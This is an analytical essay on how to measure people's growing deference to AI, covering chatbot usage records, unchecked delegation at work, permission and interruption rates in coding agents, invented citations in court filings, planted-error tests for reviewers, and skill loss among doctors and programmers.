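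### What happens outside the conversation

A transcript ends before most people act. Someone who writes "perfect, I'll send this" may not send it. Anthropic cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which people were very likely to adopt an AI's guidance, even when the stakes were high. But a company can't assume that result holds for each conversation in its records.

Transcripts also rarely show whom else a person asked. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, such as from family or professionals. The true share is probably higher, since people can consult others without telling the chatbot. Others told Claude that they were using AI because they could not get or afford a professional. Without Claude, they may have had no advice at all, and the records don't show what they would have decided alone.

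Each company also has records only of its own service. If a person checks an answer by putting the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each company's records show only that she asked once and left. If she later settles on one chatbot and believes whatever it tells her, the other two companies will record fewer requests for advice from her, even though she is deferring more.

The rate per conversation also doesn't measure how many people are affected. If severe reality distortion, at 1 in 1,300 conversations, were spread evenly among users, about a third of those who have ten conversations a week would encounter it within a year. If it were concentrated in a small group who encountered it every day, almost everyone else would never encounter it. Anthropic says that potentially disempowering conversations most often involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on personal decisions,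 which suggests some concentration, but the study did not track users across conversations.

### Following people who agree to take part

Complete histories from consenting users would solve several of these problems. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella were able to show that the change in their data came from the same people behaving differently, not from new kinds of people joining. They also found that people who started in different periods changed in parallel. Histories can cover more than one service. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini conversations that people chose to share for payment. Collecting histories of both services from the same person would show when she compares their answers and when she stops comparing them.

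Chat histories still don't record what people did next, so researchers would have to ask. They could ask people who request a verdict which way they are leaning before the answer appears, then ask a week later what they did and whom else they consulted. That would give a retention rate for everyday decisions, which neither polls nor transcripts provide. Anthropic has some of the means to do this, since its terms for research interviews allow it to combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude and to analyze several interviews with the same person together.

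If people ask for personal guidance in 6% of conversations, as they do on Claude, the 1,252 histories contain about 12,000 such requests, which is a manageable number. That is enough to follow a group over time but not an individual, since the median participant had only 60 conversations and so perhaps four requests for guidance.

Volunteers differ from typical users. All the volunteers in the four-country study did paid tasks online, and two-thirds were men. Volunteers may also delete embarrassing conversations before sharing the rest. The comparison over time is also biased because it included only people with at least 30 conversations over a year or more. It would miss someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice, regretted it and never came back. Researchers would therefore also need to find and interview people who have stopped using chatbots.

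## How much work companies and workers hand to AI without checking

Workers give AI whole tasks as well as questions, and their employer can usually find the results, such as a changed file or a sent email. A company could therefore measure how often its staff use AI's work without reading it first. Most published figures instead measure how many people use AI or how much they ask it to do, which is easier.

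### Use, handover and review

Suppose a company's staff use AI for half of their documents. In 40% of those cases they have it write the whole document, and they send out a quarter of these without reading them. AI then writes 5% of the company's documents with nobody checking them. The general relation is:

**unchecked share = share of work that uses AI × share of that work handed over whole × share of handed-over work that nobody reviews**

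Now suppose AI use spreads to three-quarters of documents, but after a few embarrassing mistakes, staff skip the reading only 15% of the time. The unchecked share falls to 4.5%, even though an adoption survey would show that AI use had grown by half.

Adoption figures cover only the first of the three factors. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, with more than 60% doing so in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. The daily figure counts an employee who asks a chatbot for a synonym every morning the same as one who lets it choose which job applicants to interview. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect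 of AI on operating profit, the same share as before, but profit depends on too many other things to show whether anyone checks the AI's work.

Even a perfect count of unchecked work would not fully measure deference, because people can also defer to AI on work they check. For example, a lawyer might read every clause of an AI-drafted contract and keep a bad one because she assumes the AI had a reason for it. The company would still record that contract as reviewed.

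### An indicator that reversed in three months

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closer to measuring how much work people hand to AI. A model sorts each sampled conversation into one of five types. Anthropic groups two of these as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the person gives Claude a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the person sends the result back for changes. Anthropic groups the other three as augmentation. In these, the person works on something together with Claude ("task iteration"), asks it for feedback ("validation") or asks it for explanations ("learning").

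In the edition called *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) gives figures for Claude.ai, its chat website, that imply this series:

| Share of Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automation | 41% | about 49% | 45% |
| All augmentation | 56% | about 47% | 52% |

The August data, published in September 2025, showed a rise in directive use, but more than half of that rise had disappeared three months later. From the August data alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that people were quickly learning to hand over whole tasks. Anthropic still thinks the underlying trend is toward automation and that August overstated its speed. That may be right, but three readings are very little evidence for a trend.

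Samples of around a million conversations make random error tiny, so chance doesn't explain the difference between readings. But each reading came from a single week, and usage varies over the year. Students, for example, ask for less help during vacations.

People may also have moved some of their directive work to another product. Suppose 390 of every 1,000 conversations on Claude.ai are directive, and people move 100 of those to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Then 290 of the remaining 900 are directive, or 32%, which matches the November figure even though nobody has become less willing to delegate. Something like this happened with programming, whose share of Claude.ai conversations fell from 40% in March 2025 to 34% in November. If departures caused that whole fall, about 90 of every 1,000 conversations left over the eight months, though not all of them would have been directive.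 Anthropic also found the shift back to augmentation in most kinds of work, so departing programmers probably explain only part of the reversal.

New users can push the directive share up even if no existing user changes their habits. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), based on a week in February 2026, found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier gave Claude fewer directive tasks than newer users did. The share may also depend on who the newcomers are. A later edition of Anthropic's index linked survey answers to usage and found that the automated share of women's sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than the share for men in similar occupations.

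The products also changed between August and November, when Claude gained the ability to create files, remember earlier conversations and follow saved instructions for particular workflows. Anthropic suggests that these features encouraged more collaboration. For example, a person who receives a finished spreadsheet could find it easier to ask for specific changes, and a further message can turn a directive conversation into another type.

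Finally, the difference between automation and augmentation can be small. Feedback loops count as automation and task iteration counts as augmentation, although both involve several rounds of changes. If a new model or a reworded definition moved 5% of conversations from automation to augmentation, that would be enough to produce the entire rise in augmentation from 47% to 52%. The June 2026 edition made comparison even harder because it replaced weekly samples with continuous ones and combined chat with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks.

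The February report also contained evidence both that delegation was rising and that it was falling. Augmentation rose slightly, which suggests that users delegated less. But by a separate rating of the conversations, they gave Claude more freedom to make decisions than they had in November.

### Thirteen exchanges or a single prompt

For that separate rating, a model scores how much Claude decides on its own, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations and translations score low because the numbers or the original text largely determine the answer. Websites, games and presentations score high because users leave many choices unspecified. The average score can therefore rise simply because people ask for more websites.

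The June 2026 edition compared similar outputs made with different products to separate the effect of the task from the effect of how people work. Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork on 26 of 31 types of output, and 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that gap came from people handing over more of the same kinds of task, and the rest came from differences in what they asked for. Better models don't fully explain the gap, since Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the same class of model, Sonnet.

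The difference is clearest for blog posts and articles. The median conversation that produced one in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single prompt from a person, although Anthropic describes the requests as similar.

Product design probably causes some of this. A chat window encourages users to reply after every answer, whereas a coding agent keeps working until it has a finished file. But someone who wants an article without much involvement may also choose Claude Code for that reason. A single prompt also doesn't mean nobody checked the article. The writer may have put detailed instructions into that prompt, then opened the file and rewritten half of it by hand, and the session wouldn't record those edits. In chat, the same person might have asked Claude for each change.

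If bloggers moved from chat to Claude Code next year, the typical number of exchanges would fall sharply even if they read their final drafts as carefully as before. An analyst would need to follow the same people within each product and treat moves between products as a separate change.

Handing over more of a task can also be a sign of skill. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judged who had made each one. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for users rated as experts in the task, compared with five for novices, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often.

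This is consistent with the idea that people who understand a problem can safely hand over more of it. But the evidence is partly circular. The model rated people as experts if they gave precise directions, asked Claude to verify the right things and corrected it more than it corrected them, and those habits would also help a session succeed. Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone later used the code.

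### Less oversight, or a different kind?

The best evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed the use of Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it acts, but users can turn on full automatic approval. They can also interrupt it while it works.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
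| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how users supervise Claude. New users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. A more worrying interpretation is that people get tired of checking, turn the prompts off and catch only a few of the problems that follow. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps uninterrupted. That figure doesn't show which interpretation is right, because someone can watch a whole turn closely and find no reason to interrupt.

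A rough calculation can test whether the extra interruptions make up for the lost approvals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts, which leaves 7% that they don't accept. If a turn contains *n* prompts and the answers are independent, the chance that the user objects at least once is:

**1 − 0.93ⁿ**

If each turn has three permission requests, users would refuse at least one in about 20% of turns. As users gain experience, automatic approval removes these requests from roughly 20 more sessions in every 100. If sessions have similar numbers of turns, this would prevent refusals in about four more turns out of 100 (0.20 × 20%), which equals the increase in interruptions. With ten requests per turn, it would prevent them in about ten. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* puts the average at around ten actions per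 user prompt, though some may not need permission. Experienced users may therefore intervene less in total, even though they interrupt more. The estimate is fragile because refusals probably cluster in a few difficult sessions, and new users may not accept requests at the same rate as experienced ones.

The 93% approval rate is weak evidence of deference by itself, much as high override rates for drug warnings are weak evidence of distrust. If nearly all proposed actions are harmless, both careful and careless users will approve nearly all of them.

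Only some interruptions are corrections. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to people supplying missing technical context or correcting it. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person had received enough help to carry on alone. If those proportions are the same at every level of experience, people interrupted to supply context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns as newcomers and 2.9% later. Some of that increase may come from experienced users attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input even if their habits had not changed.

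The experienced users are also an unusual group. The analysis, which Anthropic published on February 18, 2026, covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked letting an agent work alone had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions, so some of the apparent change with experience may come from those people leaving.

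Intervening less can also be a reasonable response to a better tool. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Hospital override rates are hard to interpret for the same reason.

A user who refuses an action at the permission prompt prevents it, whereas one who interrupts may be too late to stop the AI from deleting a file or sending an email. Only 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic sampled from other companies' software appeared irreversible, so a late interruption would often be good enough. But humans appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because Claude sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. However, customers may review the finished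 work in ways that Anthropic cannot observe.

Anthropic could test the two interpretations more directly. It could find turns in which Claude took an action the user later reversed, and check whether experienced users interrupted those turns more often than other turns. If so, they were monitoring the work. It could also measure how long people take to answer permission prompts. A user who approves a long command in half a second has not read it, and would lose very little protection by turning off the prompts.

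### Other firms' data and work outside programming

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's records of its own products, and Claude does most of the classification. The company publishes some data from the Economic Index, but outsiders cannot repeat its analysis of automatic approval. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. Because it sells agents, it also has an interest in showing that people can supervise them without constant approvals. Its agent study recommends that regulators not require a human to approve every action, which may be sound advice but also serves that interest.

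Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides a partial outside check. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, combined its customers' Claude Code activity with records of their code changes. It measured supervision as the share of each turn during which the human was active, and counted 30% or less as low. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of duration and in 83% of the longest 0.1%.

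Much of that contrast follows from the definitions. Jellyfish defines a turn as the stretch of work between one human input and the next, so a very long turn is one in which the human did little. A long turn also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent made many decisions. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish. In the telemetry, a person who interrupts an agent also looks the same as one who adds information.

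Jellyfish found that long turns with low supervision added about 11,800 net lines of code on average, compared with roughly 1,000 in long turns with high supervision. The published figures cover code changes and the time people spent during the turn, but not time spent reviewing the code afterward, so it is unclear how much of it anyone read before the company used it.

The two companies' results also suggest different explanations for changes in turn length. Anthropic found that its longest turns, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic interpreted it as a sign of growing trust. Jellyfish found that the longest turns with a new model, Opus 4.7, jumped above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. If turn length can jump and fall back within weeks of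 a release, it is a poor measure of slow changes in people's willingness to let AI work unchecked. Anthropic's figure also declined after mid-January, around the time the number of Claude Code users was doubling.

There is even less evidence about office work. In the agent study, software engineering made up nearly half of the agents' actions, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Software is also easier to check than most work, because a programmer can run it. A lawyer who wants to know whether an AI has summarized a case correctly may have to read the case. Oversight habits that work for code could therefore fail in law, finance or medicine.

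Anthropic is an early example of heavier delegation to AI. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks. A year later, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that agents' hours in interactive sessions outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. These figures don't show a change over time, because the first is people's estimate of the tasks they could delegate and the second measures how long software ran.

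Wilmers and colleagues also estimate that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, explains that the estimate comes from the average amount of text per session, so it doesn't measure how long employees actually spend reading. In a 40-hour week, reading everything would take 20 hours, so an employee who spent five hours reading would leave about three-quarters of the text unread. Some of the text is probably working notes that nobody needs to read, but the employee has to decide which parts to skip, or let an agent decide.

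AI agents already make some of the choices about what workers see. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, describes non-technical staff whose agents monitor their email and send them to-do lists. An employee who works from the list without opening the inbox may never learn what the agent left out.

Employees have responded by supervising in other ways. The share of their interactive sessions spent managing agents, including building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. This could mean that people have replaced line-by-line reading with better controls, or that agents now produce too much for anyone to follow without more agents. The shift may not generalize to other employers. One employee told the researchers about "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

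In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved changing roles and workplaces around it. Such changes can move checking from one person to another. If a marketing team stops proofreading its AI-written copy because an editor now reads all of it, the team's records will show a sharp drop in review even though the company checks as much as before.

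### What an employer could record

Software companies could measure unreviewed work fairly cheaply, because many already store each code change along with its author and whoever approved it. They could calculate:

**unreviewed rate = AI-written changes put into use that no person opened / all AI-written changes put into use**

Approval records alone would not show how carefully people review changes. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a month reviewing 100 changes, or 30 minutes on each. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that engineers at Anthropic increased their code commits fivefold in six months. If this team did the same without spending more time on review, each change would get six minutes, but the records would still show that a person had approved every one. Companies should therefore also log how long the reviewer had each change open and what they asked the author to fix, and should record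 approvals by AI reviewers and by people separately.

Review time is also an imperfect measure of how carefully people check AI-written changes. Ten minutes with a file open may include a coffee break, and an expert may need two minutes for a change that takes a beginner an hour. Smaller changes also take less time to review, and agents may split work into smaller pieces than people do. Comparing changes of similar size and risk, reviewed by the same people, would remove much of this variation. A company would need about 3,800 AI-written changes in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unreviewed rate from 10% to 12%.

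For office documents, the equivalent record would show whether anyone opened an AI draft before it was sent, how long they had it open and whether they looked at its source material. Rates of unchecked use should be reported separately for contracts and payments than for meeting notes, just as health questions should be separated from searches for opening times.

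## Uncaught errors and declining unaided skill

A log can show that someone opened an AI-written document, but not whether they read it well enough to notice a mistake. Mistakes that get past a reviewer are better evidence of deference. A reviewer who approves a correct answer may have worked it out herself or barely glanced at it. If she approves a wrong one, she had a reason to object and did not, so deference is more likely.

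It is still not certain, because she might have made the same mistake alone. Court filings that cite invented cases largely avoid this problem, because a lawyer working without AI may misremember a judgment but would almost never invent the same case as a chatbot.

A reviewer can miss an error because she didn't check or because she couldn't recognize it. One way to find out which is to tell her that the document contains a mistake and ask her to look again. If she finds it, she could have caught it the first time, but if she still can't, she lacks the knowledge and telling her to be more careful won't help.

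### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. The best-known is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 decision in a New York injury claim. According to the database, the lawyers cited at least six judgments that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

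Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains which citation errors are easy to find. A database lookup can show that a case does not exist or that its name and reference don't match. Someone has to read the judgment to find a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a real case cited for something it does not support. Looking up a case takes little legal skill, so an invented case in a lawyer's brief mostly shows a failure to check. A misrepresented case could also mean that the lawyer did not understand it.

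The two causes are harder to separate for people without a lawyer, because they may not know how to look up a case. People without a lawyer account for about 60% of the American cases in the database, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases in November 2026. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. In April he had said the rate was still rising, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

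Some of the latest decline may disappear as older decisions are added to the database. The quarterly figures imply that 944 of the cases date from before 2026, but Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives an earlier total of 712, about 90% of them from 2025. So roughly 230 of the pre-2026 cases were probably added after that count.

Courts have responded very differently. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who was dishonest about citing four invented cases and committed other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). But UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge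 who wanted sanctions. New York's state judges have not imposed large fines on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Florida's supreme court changed its rules to require that filings include a verification that the cited authorities exist.

### How cases can double while the error rate falls

The number of cases in such a database depends on five things:

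**reported cases = filings × share that use AI × share of AI drafts with an invented case × share of those that the filer misses × share of those that a court notices and reports**

Only the fourth reflects how well people check. In this invented example, all five change:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 125,000 |
| Filings that use AI | 10,000 (10%) | 40,000 (32%) |
| AI drafts with an invented case | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (2.5%) |
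| Filer misses it | 500 (50%) | 800 (80%) |
| Court notices and reports it | 100 (20%) | 200 (25%) |
| Filings with an invented case, as a share of those that use AI | 5% | 2% |

Reported cases double, while the share of AI-assisted filings with an invented case falls from 5% to 2%. A newspaper could use the first figure to argue that the problem is getting worse, and an AI company could use the second to argue the opposite. Meanwhile, people have become much worse at catching the AI's errors, which neither figure measures.

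Several of these quantities have been changing in real courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people representing themselves brought 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025, compared with a long-term average of about 11%. They also ran random samples of 200 federal complaints a year through an AI-text detector. The share it flagged rose every year, from 1% in 2023 to 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

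Estimates of AI use are uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same California complaints, depending on its settings. After calibrating their method with filings from Charlotin's database, the researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer trainees at American law firms said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

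The count also depends on how errors are detected and reported. Charlotin has built software that checks references automatically, and if more courts and opposing lawyers use such tools, they will catch a larger share of the errors. If a judge deals with a false citation without mentioning it in a decision, it isn't counted. In early June 2026 Charlotin's database listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had flagged 889 and 797. Some trackers also include doubtful cases. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

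If AI use kept rising during 2026, the decline in cases probably means that a smaller share of AI-assisted filings contained invented cases. But better AI could produce that decline even if lawyers checked its output less than before, so the decline isn't evidence that lawyers defer less.

Auditing every document would avoid relying on the errors that someone happens to notice. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did this for science, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Its conservative estimate for 2025 alone was 146,932 invented references, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of such errors. Courts could check random samples of filings in the same way. But neither audit can count the invented references that authors removed before submitting, so neither can show what share of them authors missed.

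### Planting errors among real AI outputs

An employer can measure that share by planting the errors itself. It mixes known mistakes into the AI's real output, lets reviewers work as usual and calculates:

**catch rate = planted errors that reviewers flag / planted errors that reviewers see**

Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, and screeners must press a button when they spot one. They then see a message that the picture was a test, or that they missed it. Real weapons are so rare that without these tests, supervisors could wait years to find out whether a screener notices them, and serious errors by a good AI may be similarly rare.

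A planted-error test avoids the main problem with override rates, because the number of planted errors does not fall when the AI improves. An employer could plant equally difficult errors every year and compare the share that reviewers catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 80% to 70%, it would need to plant about 290 errors each year. If it planted an error in one of every hundred outputs, reviewers would have to check about 29,000 outputs a year, which is realistic for a large insurer but not for a small law firm.

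A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error, so the employer also needs to record how often reviewers flag correct outputs. A low catch rate could also mean that reviewers are tired or careless with everyone's work. To test this, the employer could plant the same errors in drafts labeled as a colleague's. If reviewers missed more errors when the label named an AI, that would suggest deference.

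Reviewers who know that some errors are planted may check more carefully. This is good for safety, but it makes them unrepresentative of reviewers elsewhere. The employer must also prevent harm from planted errors that reviewers miss. If a pharmacist approves a planted overdose, for example, the software has to block the prescription before it reaches a patient.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposed such tests for people overseeing AI. A reply to the post objects that the tests ignore incentives. Reviewers may recognize an error but stay silent because they fear liability, or their organization may respond too slowly after they report it. For example, a nurse who flags a wrong dose in a test has finished the case, but in real life she may have to challenge a senior doctor and then wait four hours for an answer. Even a perfect catch rate in the test doesn't show whether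 the patient would get the right dose.

Fear of liability can also distort the score in the other direction. A compliance officer who notices an error may leave it unmarked because a mark would prove she knew about it. The test would count this as a miss even though she judged the case correctly. Employers could partly answer this objection by letting some harmless planted errors run through the whole reporting process and timing the correction. They would still struggle to reproduce the fear of a lawsuit in a test that everyone knows has no legal consequences.

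### Colonoscopies without the AI

People who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. The most discussed evidence comes from four Polish centers that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected growths during the examination. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced it.

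The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648) among 19 experienced doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

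The study was observational and did not randomly assign any centers to go without AI. Patients may have differed between the two periods, and the season or some other change at the centers could have affected the results. A comparison group of centers that never introduced AI would have helped rule out these explanations.

A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of unaided skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

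| Procedures with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. The measure would also miss a decline in finding smaller growths.

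The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. They also cite a finding that doctors' eyes travel a shorter distance across the screen when they use AI. If that habit carries over to unaided procedures, the Polish doctors may have been searching less thoroughly without becoming worse at recognizing what they saw. This failure to check would be easier to correct than a loss of judgment.

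Other results are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although learning over that time could again have hidden a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally. That study compared only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could explain the result.

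### Programmers who never learn the skill

People who use AI from the start may never learn to do a task without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomized experiment for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks using a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill programmers most need to catch an AI's mistakes.

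The quiz came right after a short task, so it can't show how the two groups would compare after a year on the job. Programmers might learn the library later if they kept using it. Still, the experiment had a randomly assigned comparison group, which the Polish study lacked.

### Why lost skill makes deference harder to reverse

A decline in unaided skill is usually a late sign of deference. People must first hand over enough of the work that they stop practicing, and their skill must then decline enough to measure. Even then, few employers would notice, because they rarely ask staff to work without AI.

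Declining unaided skill can make deference look justified. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and an AI is right 75% of the time. When they disagree and she has no other information, she should keep her own answer. If years of following the AI reduce her accuracy to 70%, she should follow the AI instead. By Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, her deference has gone from unwarranted to warranted because she got worse.

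If a hospital then wanted more independent judgment from its doctors, changing its policy would not be enough. Experienced doctors might recover their skills with practice, which is consistent with the Norwegian results. Younger doctors who had always worked with AI would need training from scratch, and the people who could teach them might already have retired.

### Is it a harm to lose a skill nobody needs?

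Many people can no longer do long division, and few have suffered for it. A skill is often a way to get something done, and preserving it takes time that could go to something more useful. If doctors with AI found more cancers than they had without it, patients would benefit even if the doctors' unaided performance fell. Testing these doctors without AI would then measure a situation their patients never face. Sharma and colleagues' example of the sailor who relies on GPS supports this view.

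A skill that seems unnecessary can become necessary when the tool fails. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly because of concern that an attacker could disable GPS. For navigation, society could plausibly rely on a few specialists who can work without the tool. That is harder in medicine, where the specialists would need a steady supply of patients to stay in practice, and where a hospital might need all its doctors to work unaided at once during an outage.

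People may also still need a skill to supervise a tool after the tool has taken over the work. Checking a calculator doesn't require skill at arithmetic, because anyone can use a second calculator. But if an AI misses a growth in the bowel and the doctor no longer notices such growths, the error may stay hidden until the patient develops cancer. A second AI could help, but two systems trained on similar images may miss the same growth.

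Some people also value being able to do a thing themselves, even if a machine does it better. A translator who can no longer write a good sentence without AI may feel that she has lost part of her profession, even if her clients are happier. This is a real loss to her, but it is weak evidence that anyone has lost control over decisions. An employer who wants to learn about control should test the skills people need to catch the AI's mistakes. For example, the employer should test whether a programmer can find the fault in a piece of code, rather than whether she can write the code from memory.

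## Which indicators give early warning and how reliable each is

A fall in unaided skill would reveal growing deference only after much of the damage was done, so researchers would prefer an earlier indicator. To find one, they first have to decide which outcome it should precede.

A reasonable early warning sign is a fall in the retention rate, which is how often doctors, judges, loan officers and others keep their own judgment in consequential decisions when an AI disagrees. This rate comes close to measuring deference itself, and it would probably fall before skills fade. It doesn't show how often people give up right answers or how often they no longer form a judgment at all, so researchers would also need to know both.

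An indicator's usefulness also depends on how early it gives warning. Two months' warning of a fall in retention could help a hospital that can change its software in a week, but a legislature working at the EU's pace would need several years' warning. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

### Three tests of whether one measure leads another

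Economists have long looked for early signs of recessions, and their methods would work for deference as well.

The simplest way to test whether an indicator gives early warning is to compare turning points. An analyst marks when each series switched between rising and falling, and checks which switched first. If each series were equally likely to turn first, the indicator would lead five times out of five about 3% of the time, so even a lenient test needs five turning points. ChatGPT use has only risen in Pew's surveys since 2023, so it has no turning points to compare.

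Another method is to correlate the candidate with later values of the target. For each lag *k*, the analyst calculates:

**r(k) = correlation between the indicator at time t − k and the target at time t**

If people stop checking sources half a year before they stop contradicting the AI, the correlation in quarterly data should be strongest at *k* = 2. A peak at zero means the two move together, and a peak at a negative *k* means the candidate lags. Analysts who test many lags need to correct for chance, because if there is no real relationship, at least one of seven independent tests will be significant at the 5% level about 30% of the time.

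Forecasting is the most demanding test. The analyst builds a formula that includes the indicator from, say, five years of data, then uses it unchanged to predict retention over the next three years. The indicator is useful only if these forecasts are more accurate than those based on past retention alone, since a rate that fell last quarter will often fall again. The analyst should also use only the figures that were available when each forecast would have been made. For example, Charlotin's database of court cases has gained many older cases, so its current count for 2025 includes information that nobody had in 2025.

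An indicator can pass all three tests and still fail later. If search habits changed before hospital habits only because chatbots reached the public first, a product that reaches hospitals first could reverse the order.

### Why two years of data are not enough

Suppose researchers have eight quarterly readings of both source checking and retention. To pass the usual 5% test, the correlation between them must exceed

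**r = t / √(t² + n − 2)**

where *n* is the number of pairs and *t* is a value from a standard statistical table, 2.447 for eight pairs. The threshold is 2.447 / √(5.99 + 6), or about 0.71.

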